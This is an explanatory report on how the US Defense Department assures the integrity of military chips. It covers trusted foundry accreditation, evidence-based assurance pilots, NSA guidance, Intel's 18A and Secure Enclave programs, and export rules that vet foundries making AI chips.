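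The danger is still mostly in the future, because nearly all chiplets in a package now come from one designer and one manufacturer. As packages mix more suppliers, the assembler will also need to confirm that each chiplet is the one it ordered. Many schemes give this job to a single trusted chiplet, which *InterPUF* (2026) criticises as a single point of failure. It proposes a distributed check that combines physically unclonable functions with multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result together without revealing their own data. This check could expose a substituted chiplet, but a chiplet that left its foundry with a Trojan would still pass.

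## What does the Defense Department do when no accredited supplier can make the chip?

The clearest public example is the custom chip that new military GPS receivers need to process the M-code signal. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to jam, and an enemy can broadcast false ones, so the military's newer M-code signal is stronger and encrypted. The Pentagon refused to exempt the chip from the accreditation rule, but the program won approval to use a commercial foundry under its own protections. That arrangement led to quantifiable assurance, the Department's data-based method of checking chips.

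### How the GPS program got access to a commercial foundry

The program had to satisfy export law as well as the accreditation rule. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict foreigners' access to American military technology, including design data. According to Coleman's panel, no ITAR-compliant foundry offered the technology the receivers needed either. GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process did not comply until 2020. The program manager would not ask companies to bid until they had a clear way to get the chip made.

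The program argued that a chip should not fall under ITAR if it has no military features when it leaves the foundry. Contractors could add those features afterwards by loading data into the finished chip. Pentagon officials worked out a clarification of the rules, which the government published in 2019. The State Department then ruled that the contractors' chips were not ITAR items as manufactured.

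Withholding the military features could not stop someone at the foundry from altering the circuit, so the program also drew up a plan to protect against tampering and consulted DARPA, Sandia and the laboratories of the Joint Federated Assurance Center. The whole effort took more than two years, and the program asked for bids in December 2019.

Under the plan, contractors had to give the laboratories all their design information. They could hand over circuit descriptions and test results fairly easily. But chip designers license many ready-made circuits from other companies, and confidentiality agreements kept some of these from the laboratories. The laboratories therefore could not rebuild the complete designs to check them independently, and would have missed a Trojan in any circuit they did not receive.

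Coleman's panel concluded prematurely that the program had shown that commercial foundries can meet the Department's requirements. The program had shown that a military customer could get permission to use a commercial foundry, but in August 2023 the contractors were still designing and verifying the chips, so there was not yet evidence that the protections worked on a finished chip.

### What quantifiable assurance looks for

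In its budget request for fiscal year 2018, the Department of Defense planned for its laboratories to check chips when the Trusted Foundry Program had no suitable option. It admitted that the laboratories had trouble with chips below 45 nanometres, FPGAs and licensed circuits, and with the time each analysis took. NDIA's working group of government and industry engineers instead recommended creating a review process to approve commercial fabrication for selected military chips.

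Quantifiable assurance makes use of the measurements that foundries already take and the files that design teams already keep of their tests. In outline, the method has four steps:

1. The military program chooses a level of assurance, which determines the threats it must address.
2. The design team and the foundry hand over the data that bear on each threat.
3. Analysts compare the data with the criteria for that level.
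4. The program office decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

The table builds on examples from Coleman's panel.

| Data | Warning sign | What it might mean |
|---|---|---|
| List of licensed circuits and a floorplan of the chip | A block on the floorplan matches nothing on the list | Someone added circuitry to the design |
| Times at which a lot (a batch of wafers) passed each step | The lot waited for hours with no recorded reason | Someone had an opportunity to tamper with it |
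| Machine settings and measurements | One lot received different treatment from the others | Someone changed the process to weaken the chips |
| Counts of wafers started, scrapped and shipped | The numbers do not add up | Someone kept or made extra chips |

If a foundry starts a lot of 25 wafers, ships 22 and records two as broken, one wafer is missing. That wafer could hold about 600 copies of a one-square-centimetre chip, enough for someone to study the design or alter a few chips and slip them into a later delivery.

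Each warning sign can also have an innocent cause. A lot may wait because a machine broke down, or receive unusual treatment because an engineer was correcting a fault. More checks also produce more false alarms. If analysts compared 1,000 independent measurements from each lot with their normal ranges, and a reading from an untouched lot fell outside its range once in 1,000 times, about 63 percent of untouched lots would raise at least one alarm. Analysts need to combine several kinds of evidence to separate sabotage from ordinary trouble, for example by checking whether an unexplained delay coincided with a change in the wafer count.

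The method suits highly automated factories best. Old plants with little automation don't record enough data for analysts to work with, so the panel thought those plants should keep relying on controls over people. Checking data also doesn't satisfy the laws on classified information, which limit access by clearance and nationality. The method works only if the foundry is willing to hand over its records and has not falsified them.

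### The RAMP pilot

The Department tested the method through the Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP) program, with Microsoft as the main contractor. RAMP was meant to show that the military could use advanced commercial technology without depending on a closed, secure factory. Engineers designed the chips in a Microsoft cloud system approved for sensitive but unclassified information.

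The defence contractors BAE Systems and Raytheon supplied three designs. BAE's were a processor for spacecraft and a chip that combines analogue and digital circuits, and Raytheon's was a digital transceiver built as a chiplet. Two designs went to Intel for its Intel 16 process, and the third went to GlobalFoundries for its 12LP process, which belongs to the 12-nanometre generation. Design work began in November 2021, the teams sent the designs to the foundries in December 2022, and the foundries finished the wafers in May 2023. This phase of RAMP was due to end that August.

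Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data the government requested. Nearly all of it came from records that companies already keep. The exception was country of origin, which matters to a program concerned with foreign interference. Design teams also had to check licensed circuits for signs of tampering, which they do not normally do.

The analysts reviewed the design data and found inconsistencies, gaps and vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed before. Coleman's panel did not describe them, so it is hard to know how serious they were. The review of the manufacturing data was still under way when the panel reported.

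RAMP was designed to find problems in a draft standard, and it tested only the lowest level of assurance. It did not cover packaging, one of the stages the panel considered most vulnerable. The panel did not describe any trial in which someone secretly altered a design or production record to see whether the analysts would notice. Without such a trial, the pilot can show that companies can supply the data, but not how often the data would expose a saboteur.

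The pilot also did not use technology more advanced than accredited suppliers could offer by the time it ended. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process in March 2023, while the pilot's wafers were still in production, and Intel 16 has an older node label. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether a foundry making 3-nanometre chips would share its records with a small military customer.

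### Secret data, mismatched files and too few people

Companies' reluctance to share proprietary data was one of the main obstacles. Some licences allowed only named individuals to see the circuits they covered. Some makers of chip-design software required a confidentiality agreement before anyone could see their tools' output, which evaluators need to check a design. The panel doubted that such case-by-case arrangements would work for many programs at once.

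The data also arrived in different formats and levels of detail. Employees compiled much of it by hand, and analysts then had to go through an enormous volume of files. Reviews went faster after the first, once everyone had learned the process and the contractors and foundries had set up procedures. The panel expected standard formats and automation to reduce the work further, and suggested that machine learning could help analysts with tasks such as tracking the location of masks.

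The pilot's participants also had not agreed on how to respond to an alarm. If analysts find a suspicious delay months after it happened, the chips may already be finished, and the program must choose between accepting them and paying for a new batch. Participants treated every threat as equally serious, which didn't help programs decide which alarms justified the expense. The panel recommended using the data to estimate the remaining risk instead of passing or failing each chip.

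The Department had assigned few people to this work. Its research and engineering office told the panel that the pilot programs, RAMP and one other, had the equivalent of fewer than four full-time staff, most of them support contractors. The office counted 215 in its wider technical work on chip assurance, but the panel could not tell how much of their time went to quantifiable assurance.

### Must the new method first prove itself equal?

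By the time RAMP began, the DoD Office of Inspector General was already examining a planned move away from the Trusted Foundry model. Its *Project Announcement* (2020) described the replacement as a "Zero-Trust" model, meaning one that does not assume any supplier is honest. The office's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) calls the replacement quantifiable assurance and assesses how well the Department had prepared for the change. The office lists the full report as controlled information, so the public cannot see its evidence.

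In July 2022, a congressional committee made the Department's position public by quoting a letter the Department had sent to the Inspector General. The letter said that the Department could not plan a transition until the new method was proven to give protection "equal to or greater than" that of the Trusted Foundry model. The committee feared that this condition would be an "insurmountable hurdle", since it is hard to prove that any security system works, and ordered the review that Coleman led.

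The committee was more optimistic than the evidence then allowed. It reasoned that commercial companies use such data every day to control quality and protect their designs, while making millions of chips at low cost. But quality control mainly looks for accidental faults, and it may be less effective against a saboteur, who can choose changes that stay within the normal range.

*DoD Microelectronics Policy, Standards and Guidance* (Rink, 2022), a presentation from the Pentagon's research office, quoted the office's leadership as calling quantifiable assurance a proposal that "has not been verified or validated". The office had formed a red team to look for weaknesses in the method and its pilots. Six months later Rink quoted the same leadership as saying that there was no known substitute for the Trusted Foundry model.

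The Department had good reason to keep a working arrangement until it had a replacement, especially for classified chips. But its condition for switching requires comparing the replacement with the Trusted Foundry model, which is impossible because nobody has measured how well that model prevents tampering. The program's clean record can't replace that measurement, since the number of chips that inspectors examined is unknown. The Department could have planned a transition that depended on later test results.

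A blind trial would provide some of the missing evidence. One team could plant changes in designs and production records, and another could look for them, much as the researchers in Bochum did with microscope images. The trial could estimate how often analysts catch known kinds of tampering, but not how often they would catch attacks that the first team didn't think of.

### Adding layers to commercial production

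Coleman's panel rejected the choice between the two methods. It also called the newer one's name, "quantifiable assurance," a misnomer because assurance cannot be measured. Analysts can count wafers and measure delays, but the chance of sabotage also depends on an enemy's skill, motives and opportunities, which factory records do not show. The panel thought experts could still judge the evidence and reach a reasoned conclusion.

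It proposed starting with ordinary commercial production and adding layers of protection, which it called overlays, according to what each program needs.

| What the program is buying | What the Department adds to commercial production |
|---|---|
| An ordinary commercial chip | Nothing |
| A chip that needs better protection against tampering | Independent checks of design and manufacturing data |
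| An export-controlled chip | The data checks, plus limits on access by foreigners |
| A classified chip | The data checks, plus cleared staff and secure handling |

Under this scheme, the Trusted Foundry Program would remain as the top layer for classified chips, but those chips would also undergo the data checks. The panel wanted the checks there to make up for the program's assumption that commercial quality control ensures integrity.

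The classified layer does not require a separate production line. Engineers would design the chip on a classified network, because the whole design is easiest to steal at that stage. The foundry would then restrict access to masks and wafers, and cleared staff would oversee their handling. A commercial foundry would find this proposal much easier to accept than a dedicated military factory.

The panel had heard cost estimates for the classified layer ranging from $200 million to $5 billion, and did not find them credible without supporting analysis. It gave no estimate of its own. The lower figure is less than the Department pays GlobalFoundries in an average year under its current ten-year contract, while the higher one exceeds that contract's total value of $3.1 billion. The panel also found that the Department had not worked out what the data checks would cost or how long they would take.

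The panel borrowed a British safety principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", to decide how much protection is enough. A program keeps reducing a risk until the next step would require far more money, time or trouble than the reduction is worth. By this standard, the newer method could be worth using before anyone proves it equal to the older one. The panel warned against using the newer method's immaturity as an excuse to do nothing. The principle's weakness is that someone still has to judge how much harm sabotage of a weapon would do and how likely it is, with little evidence about either.

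The panel hoped that standard layers would become products that several foundries, including some in Europe, Japan and Taiwan, could sell to the military. DMEA's ownership rule excludes most of these countries, so the plan would require a major change in who may supply sensitive chips. Under the proposal, a board led by the NSA would write the standards, DMEA would accredit the layers, and a new office would help military programs use them.

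William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, welcomed the review. He called access to the commercial supply chain "absolutely essential" but said it carried inherent risks, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Officials were developing the proposal's data checks for custom chips and FPGAs, but commercial parts, which make up most of what the military buys, had none.

### The standards Congress ordered

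Section 224 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 had already given the Department until 1 January 2021 to set common standards for buying chips and related services. The standards had to cover where a chip is made, who owns the company, who works there, who can see the manufacturing data, and how reliable the supply is (Rink, 2023, *Microelectronics Policy, Standards and Guidance*). Congress wanted standards that commercial buyers and allied governments could also use, rather than purely military ones.

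The list combines the ownership and workforce criteria central to DMEA's accreditation with the manufacturing data central to quantifiable assurance. A company that met such a standard might be able to sell to a bank, a power company and the military without a separate review for each.

The Department missed the deadline. In February 2023 Rink listed draft standards for custom chips and FPGAs, but only a plan for commercial parts. The Department was working with the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates standards, to find commercial rules it could adopt. Chip companies had repeatedly asked for a kind of scoreboard showing what a buyer of secure chips expected. In August 2023, more than two and a half years after the deadline, Coleman's panel reported that the work was still under way.

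Every foundry has its own secret manufacturing process, so no standard can prescribe each step. The panel suggested standardising the results a supplier must achieve and the data it must provide. Each supplier would then make an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the chip to evidence and states the assumptions behind the claim. An analyst who doubts the claim can see which assumption to question.

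### Three levels of assurance

The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance for deciding how much protection custom chips, FPGAs and similar devices need. Program staff first assess what would happen to the country if the whole system failed or an enemy subverted it, then how much the system depends on the chip. A chip that controls the lights on a missile launcher would therefore need less protection than one that controls the launch.

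Level 1 is for systems whose failure would weaken the government's capabilities but leave the essential ones available. Level 3 is for systems whose failure could cause "exceptionally grave harm" or threaten the government's existence, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *NSA Posts Cybersecurity Technical Report on DOD’s Customizable Microelectronics*. Level 2 lies between them.

Level 1 also limits the attacks a program has to consider. In its guidance for FPGAs, the NSA describes these as the attacks an enemy is most likely to try, because they achieve a lot with little investment. They need only one point of access and use publicly available technology. They can disable or subvert a system, and the attacker can aim and control them. By contrast, an attack that crippled random copies of a popular chip would be hard to aim at one weapon.

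NSA covered FPGAs first, which made sense because the accreditation rule does not apply to them and programs had little other guidance. By June 2023 it had published guidance for all three levels, and has since revised some of it. *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), NSA's guide for level 2, lists ten threats. In one, an attacker alters the FPGA maker's design software so that it could insert a flaw when a customer uses it. For each threat, the guide describes several possible protections and the documents a program should keep as evidence.

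A program reaches level 2 once it has addressed all ten threats. The levels record which precautions a program has taken and don't measure the probability that a chip is free of tampering. They are still useful because two programs at the same level should have considered the same threats, and a reviewer can check their documents. Their value depends on whether the list includes the attacks an enemy would actually use.

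### The 2025 instruction

On 27 June 2025, the Department issued Instruction 5200.50, which made evidence about a chip an approved way to meet the Department's needs, alongside accreditation. In a December 2016 law, Congress had called for a policy on access to trusted chips. The instruction cites that law but not section 224.

The Department of Defense dropped the word "quantifiable" and instead used the term "evidence-based assurance", which it defined as confidence justified by a logical evaluation of evidence. Coleman's panel had recommended something similar. The evidence should include test results, the chip's security features, precautions against counterfeits, and a strategy for managing licensed circuits.

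The evidence should also include whether the program used an accredited supplier. Under the instruction, accreditation is therefore both a route of its own and one piece of evidence among several. For example, a program could use a commercial foundry and an accredited packaging company, and cite the packager's accreditation to support its case for the whole chip.

The definition of a trusted chip has also changed. DMEA's definition of trust concerns people and processes, but the instruction defines a trusted chip as one that works as intended and has no exploitable vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental. This is more demanding, because honest and careful staff can still make a design error that an enemy later exploits.

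The instruction does not specify how much evidence is enough. It leaves DMEA to set procedures and criteria for evidence-based assurance, in addition to its criteria for accrediting suppliers. Until the assurance criteria are clear, two programs could look at the same test results and reach different decisions. Programs have somewhat less freedom with custom chips, because the instruction favors accredited suppliers when they are available.

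### New guidance for custom chips

The NSA published its first detailed guidance for custom chips on 25 August 2026, three years after it completed the first set for FPGAs. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists a catalogue of threats and a report on best practices for level 1, both from that date. The catalogue sorts the threats into 18 categories, including attacks on design requirements, computer systems, design software and licensed circuits, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The NSA had not yet published the two reports it planned for levels 2 and 3, which cover the custom chips that matter most to national security.

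*NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the NSA rates threats to ASICs by much the same factors it used for FPGAs, such as the access and resources an attacker would need. A program chooses from several protections for each threat. Program offices must also work out themselves which threats apply to their chips, and a small office may lack the expertise to do so.

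Under the guidance, programs must still use accredited suppliers and processes unless they request a waiver, according to Rambus, a company that sells security circuits for chips. If any part of the design or manufacturing takes place outside the accredited system, the program should add checks for that part. This would apply to the GPS receiver's commercial foundry and to a circuit licensed from an unaccredited company, even if an accredited foundry makes the chip. Rambus has a commercial interest in encouraging such checks, but its account fits the Department's earlier policy.

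A program that uses accredited suppliers at every step may still add checks if it thinks they are necessary, but the guidance does not recommend them by default. Coleman's panel, by contrast, wanted independent data checks beneath every layer, including the classified one.

The level 1 report mainly covers a single chip in its own package. It does not cover the firmware and software that run on the chip, and it treats confidentiality largely as a separate matter. Packages that combine several chips are outside its main scope, though some of the advice may apply to them. Raytheon's transceiver from the RAMP pilot, for example, is a chiplet, meant to share a package with other chips. A program that followed the guidance for each chip would still have to find its own way of checking the finished package.

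## Have new American factories restored accredited access to the most advanced chips?

The new factories have restored access only in part. The most advanced process publicly known to have DMEA accreditation is still GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre one. Intel and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC now make chips in the United States on processes several generations more advanced, but neither company is publicly known to hold accreditation for them.

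A factory in the United States would keep running if an earthquake or a blockade closed the plants in Taiwan, so its location helps keep chips available. But accreditation also depends on who owns the factory, whether its staff hold clearances, and how it controls designs, masks and wafers.

| Factory | Process in volume production | Ownership | DMEA accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, New York | 12 nm | Majority owner in Abu Dhabi, kept at a distance by a proxy board | Category 1A since 2023 |
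| Intel, Arizona | 18A | American, with the US government as a large shareholder | None publicly known |
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm | Taiwanese | None publicly known, and DMEA's ownership rule stands in the way |

### RAMP-C and the 18A process

The Defense Department chose Intel in August 2021 for a program called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial, or RAMP-C. The program was meant to help build a leading-edge foundry business in the United States that both commercial and defence customers could use. The similarly named RAMP pilot instead tested data checks on chip designs.

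It centred on 18A, Intel's newest process, named for 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nanometres. In an 18A transistor, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides, reducing leakage. Power reaches the transistors from the back of the wafer, leaving more room for signal wiring on the front. eeNews Europe describes 18A as a competitor to TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

In *Intel Secure Enclave*, Gleason, an Intel executive, estimates that the newer process offers five times the power efficiency or twice the performance of the older Intel 16 process, with circuits up to ten times smaller. These are a seller's figures, but they show why designers of satellites and radars, who have little power to spare, want newer processes.

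RAMP-C had three phases. Intel first developed the process, design tools and ready-made circuits that customers would need. It then brought in the customers, and in the third phase it supported the manufacture and testing of early prototypes of defence products.

Nvidia, Qualcomm, Microsoft and IBM joined RAMP-C in its first two phases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*. Boeing and Northrop Grumman followed in July 2023. Two smaller defence suppliers, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, took part in the third phase, which the Department awarded in April 2024.

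The program paid for test chips. To design a chip, engineers need a process design kit, a set of files that describes what a foundry's process can make and how its transistors behave. Companies normally wait for a finished kit, because changes to an unfinished one can force them to redo their work. Stu Pann, who then ran Intel's foundry business, told Tom's Hardware that the funding let IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia work with unfinished kits. In return, Intel learned how potential customers rated 18A on power, performance, area and cost.

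Intel (2026) announced the completion of RAMP-C on 28 July 2026. It did not describe the defence prototypes or give their test results, and it named no customer who had since ordered production chips. The roster is weak evidence of commercial demand, since the government was covering the costs. Nvidia, for example, later bought $5 billion of Intel's shares without committing to have Intel make any of its chips.

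Intel has since designed at least one chip for the government on 18A. *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* (James, 2026) describes a processor for use in orbit that combines 18A processor cores with graphics circuitry made on the older Intel 3 process. Intel based it on its Panther Lake laptop chip, so the government did not have to pay for an entirely new design.

### Secure Enclave

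RAMP-C produced prototypes, and a larger program called Secure Enclave is meant to cover production. On 16 September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for it (Intel, 2024). The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, but the Pentagon was to oversee the work. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes the aim as being able to produce the advanced chips the military itself requires.

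Tom's Hardware reports that Congress required CHIPS Act money to pay for Secure Enclave, which reduced Intel's commercial subsidy. Intel's main grant came to $7.86 billion in November 2024, down from the $8.5 billion first proposed.

The Secure Enclave award is almost the same size as the Department's $3.1 billion contract with GlobalFoundries, but it is a subsidy to expand secure manufacturing, while the contract supplies chips and related services over ten years. The two sums are therefore a poor guide to how many chips the military will get from each company.

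Gleason calls Secure Enclave a "protected overlay in Intel's commercial manufacturing environment" and says it covers design, fabrication and advanced packaging. Intel is developing it with the Department of the Air Force. Coleman's panel proposed similar overlays in 2023, but wanted DMEA to accredit them. Intel does not explain in its public descriptions who checks the Secure Enclave overlay, or against what standard.

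### Has DMEA accredited Intel?

Intel's public statements do not settle whether DMEA has accredited any of its sites. Neither the July 2026 announcement nor Gleason's article mentions DMEA accreditation, although both repeatedly use the word "trusted" or "secure". Other suppliers have publicised their accreditation, including GlobalFoundries, which announced Category 1A status for Malta, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries*. Intel probably does not have an accredited 18A line, since it would likely have publicised such a strong selling point, but a program that wants to place an order should check DMEA's current list.

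SGS (2025), a commercial inspection company, certified that Intel Foundry's information security meets ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard. The certificate runs until November 2028 and covers chip manufacturing, advanced packaging and silicon photonics. It shows that an outside auditor found a working system for protecting information, but it does not establish that staff hold security clearances or that Intel can account for every wafer in a classified order.

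If Intel seeks accreditation, it may need more than one, because its 18A work is spread over several sites. eeNews Europe reported that Intel would build the RAMP-C defence chips in Oregon, where it develops its processes, while its main factory for 18A is in Chandler, Arizona.

In 2023 Coleman's panel found that the Department had no plan to accredit anything more advanced than 12 nanometres. The Department now has a funded plan for secure production on a far newer process, which addresses part of the problem behind that finding. It has not publicly announced a plan to accredit that production, but it may not need to, since the 2025 instruction also allows evidence about the chip itself. Classified designs would still need a cleared site and cleared staff.

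### The government as a shareholder

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy a 9.9 percent stake in Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, all of which it had already promised to Intel. Intel remained responsible for delivering Secure Enclave.

The government's stake in Intel does not directly affect accreditation. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it cannot use its shares to order Intel to keep a manufacturing process running. The announced terms also did not reserve any factory capacity for the military.

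One term addresses the danger that Intel might sell its factories, as IBM did. If Intel's share of its foundry business falls below 51 percent within five years, the government may buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. That would dilute the other shareholders if the market price were higher, which gives them a reason to oppose a sale. The term would not stop Intel from keeping its factories but giving up on newer processes, as GlobalFoundries did in 2018.

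### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC began volume production of 4-nanometre chips near Phoenix, Arizona, in late 2024. It planned to start making 3-nanometre chips in a second factory there in 2027. Even the 4-nanometre process is much more advanced than any DMEA is known to have accredited.

American-made wafers for advanced processors have still had to go abroad for packaging. In 2025, Nvidia's AI chips from Arizona went to Taiwan for the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory, a stage where Coleman's panel rated the risk of tampering as high. TSMC and the packaging company Amkor both planned to do this work in Arizona, but Amkor did not expect to start production until 2028.

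Ownership is a bigger obstacle to accreditation. TSMC's Arizona factory meets DMEA's location requirement, but its parent company is Taiwanese. GlobalFoundries got around a similar problem with a proxy board of American citizens. That would be harder for TSMC, because a proxy board would have to limit contact between the factory and its parent. GlobalFoundries' main owner is an investment fund, which can leave manufacturing to others, but TSMC's Arizona factory depends on its parent for its manufacturing processes and many of its experienced engineers.

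The ITAR export rules are a further difficulty because they apply to foreign staff even inside the United States. Samsung, which is building an advanced factory in Texas, would face the same problems because it is South Korean.

The military can still use TSMC's chips, because the accreditation rule exempts commercial parts and allows exceptions for custom ones. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) therefore goes too far in stating that foreign ownership and production prevent the Department from using most advanced commercial chips.

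### The National Academies' diagnosis

In that report, which Congress had requested, the National Academies committee also criticized the accreditation system more broadly, finding that the program's factories "do not align with those used by the advanced semiconductor industry". The Department had accredited factories willing to accept its conditions, while the newest technology was developed elsewhere. As a result, the Department lacked access to current manufacturing and to the ready-made circuits that designers develop for the newest processes.

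The National Academies committee, citing a 2021 press article, reported that only 2 percent of the Department's chips come from the trusted supply chain, a figure Coleman's panel had not given. Like the panel's finding, the figure does not measure compliance.

Accreditation was also not worth the effort for many suppliers, because the Department's orders were often too small. Many of the 16 accredited foundries were the only source of what they made, so the military could lose access to a technology if a single company left. DMEA had accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre line, but the committee described access to it as quite limited so far.

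The committee's main argument was economic. Because leading-edge foundries depend on commercial customers, the Department would have to give up some of its usual security controls to use them. The committee wrote that as long as foreign companies lead, the Department must choose between the most advanced chip and a trusted one.

That choice looks less stark than in 2024, because Intel has since brought 18A into production. If Secure Enclave works as planned, the Department will have chips close to the leading edge and made under added security. The committee was right that this would require a commercial factory with other customers.

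Its recommendations followed from the diagnosis:

- The Department should move faster on evidence-based assurance and revise the policies that keep it out of commercial factories.
- Once the new system is in place, managers of military programs should be able to buy chips without further review.
- The Department should become a "fast follower", the first military in the world to use each new commercial process, even though commercial customers will get there before it.
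- The government should help finance new factories in return for guaranteed access to part of their capacity.

For that last exchange, the committee suggested that the government pay a percentage of the cost of developing a process and building a factory. In an emergency, it could then claim up to the same percentage of the factory's output at commercial prices. In normal times, the company could sell the unused capacity to anyone. For example, if the government paid 5 percent of the cost of a factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month, it could claim up to 1,000 a month, far more than most military programs need.

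The committee also thought it would be reasonable for the government to take a minority share in a foundry in exchange for access to capacity. The government took a minority share in Intel in 2025, but the announced terms of the deal did not include access to capacity.

The Department adopted part of the committee's advice in June 2025, when it issued an instruction that made evidence-based assurance official policy. The proposal to let program managers buy without further review is harder to defend. The committee accepted that commercial partnerships would bring more security risk but did not estimate how much, and the Department had not yet shown how reliably the new checks would catch tampering.

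### Could Intel become another IBM?

The Department's plans for the most advanced chips now depend heavily on one company, Intel, as they did on IBM when it held the foundry contract. In November 2025 Blessing warned that the Department was unprepared for commercial decisions Intel might make, and compared the danger to GlobalFoundries' decision to stop at 12 nanometres. He was unsure whether Intel would stay committed to 18A, or whether its manufacturing business would survive.

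If Intel retired 18A, a program could be left with a chip design that no other foundry could make without extensive changes. Blessing wanted the Department to prepare alternatives in advance. He also proposed that users of 18A form a coalition and get regular updates on Intel's plans, including those for its next process, 14A.

The case for relying on Intel starts with the lack of other American candidates. Intel describes itself as the only US company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge chips. In Fortune (2025), former Intel directors argued that the country's plans for AI and self-sufficiency were in jeopardy without American-owned, leading-edge factories at home. But they also wrote that Intel appeared to be dropping out of the race, which they blamed on its attempt to run a foundry serving companies that compete with its own products.

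Intel also has more reason than IBM had to keep making chips. IBM earned most of its money elsewhere, but Intel needs 18A for its own processors, which keep the factory busy even without outside customers. Intel launched its first 18A processors, a line of laptop chips, in January 2026 (Intel).

That protection has limits, because Intel can buy from its competitors too. According to American Affairs, outside factories made about 30 percent of the silicon in Intel's chips in April 2024, and Intel depended on TSMC for its most complex products. Intel's foundry business lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Outside customers brought in $293 million, about 5 percent of its revenue.

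### Yields and customers since the warning

Blessing based his doubts about 18A partly on an August 2025 press report of quality problems and low yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In October 2025 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that yields were good enough for Intel to supply products but not yet good enough for it to earn a proper profit.

Low yields would matter less to the military than to Intel. If a wafer has room for 600 chips, a yield of 90 percent gives 540 working ones and a yield of 50 percent gives 300. A program that needs 500 chips would have to buy two wafers instead of one, but the extra wafer would cost little compared with designing the chip. Intel would get 44 percent fewer working chips from every wafer, which could decide whether the process makes money. Yields therefore matter to the Department mainly because they affect whether Intel keeps 18A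 going.

The launch of the laptop chips shows that Intel can make 18A products in quantity, but not how much they cost to make. Evidence of demand from outside customers came later and is still limited. According to *Intel to co-develop and manufacture Fortinet's next-gen firewall ASIC on Intel 4* (James, 2026), the security company Fortinet became a named foundry customer in July 2026, but for the older Intel 4 process.

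On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for the company's 18A chip process, without naming the customer. Rojas (2026) reports in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that the customer chose a newer version, 18A-P. Microsoft also expanded a deal to use Intel's advanced packaging. A single customer of unknown size will not pay for a leading-edge factory, but a year earlier Intel had no outside customers for 18A.

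In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or drop 14A, the successor to 18A, if it could not find a major outside customer. A year later it committed to volume production of 14A in 2028. This makes a sudden exit like GlobalFoundries' less likely for now, although Intel is losing money on manufacturing and could change its mind again. If 14A succeeds, Intel would also have to decide sooner how long to keep 18A running for weapons that stay in service for decades.

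### A contract for more than one foundry

The Department has also begun to look for other suppliers. In 2026 DMEA asked foundries to bid for a program called Rapid Assured Access, with proposals due on 6 August (DMEA's *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)*, 2026). According to G2Xchange, it is meant to give military programs quick, long-term access to foundries, whatever the size or classification of the project. TAPO would sign the contracts for the whole Department, so each program would not have to negotiate its own.

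DMEA plans to choose several companies and spend up to $500 million, according to GovCon Wire's *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*. Bidders must already run production-qualified foundries in the United States and offer several manufacturing technologies. Spreading orders among several foundries would make the military less dependent on any one. But the program is worth at most about a sixth of the GlobalFoundries contract, which is too little to persuade a company to develop a new process or keep an unprofitable one.

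## How do US export rules already approve firms that design and package AI chips?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, also vets chip companies. It keeps lists of companies that it trusts to tell the truth about the chips they design or package. BIS does this to keep powerful AI chips away from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, while DMEA accredits suppliers to protect military chips from spies and saboteurs.

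BIS created the lists in January 2025 in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually known as the foundry due diligence rule. Under this rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any advanced logic chip they export is a restricted AI chip, unless a trusted company vouches for facts that show otherwise. A logic chip processes data rather than storing it as a memory chip does.

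### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

A die is a single chip cut from a wafer, before packaging. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that TSMC had made the main computing die in AI processors sold by the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020.

The order had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC had reportedly made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, which ordered the chips as if they were its own products. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC later faced a possible US penalty of $1 billion and cut ties with other customers that raised similar concerns.

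BIS describes the same trick in its rule, without mentioning the case, and adds that the risk "is not hypothetical". It also explains why a foundry might not notice. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and even with the file, the foundry may not be able to tell how fast the chip is. A customer can also have a modest-looking die packaged elsewhere as part of a much more powerful product.

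BIS had already warned foundries in October 2023 to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked, very fast memory that AI processors use. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the warning did not cover, could also exceed its performance limits.

### Which chips count as restricted AI chips

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance:

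total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is enough for BIS to restrict it.

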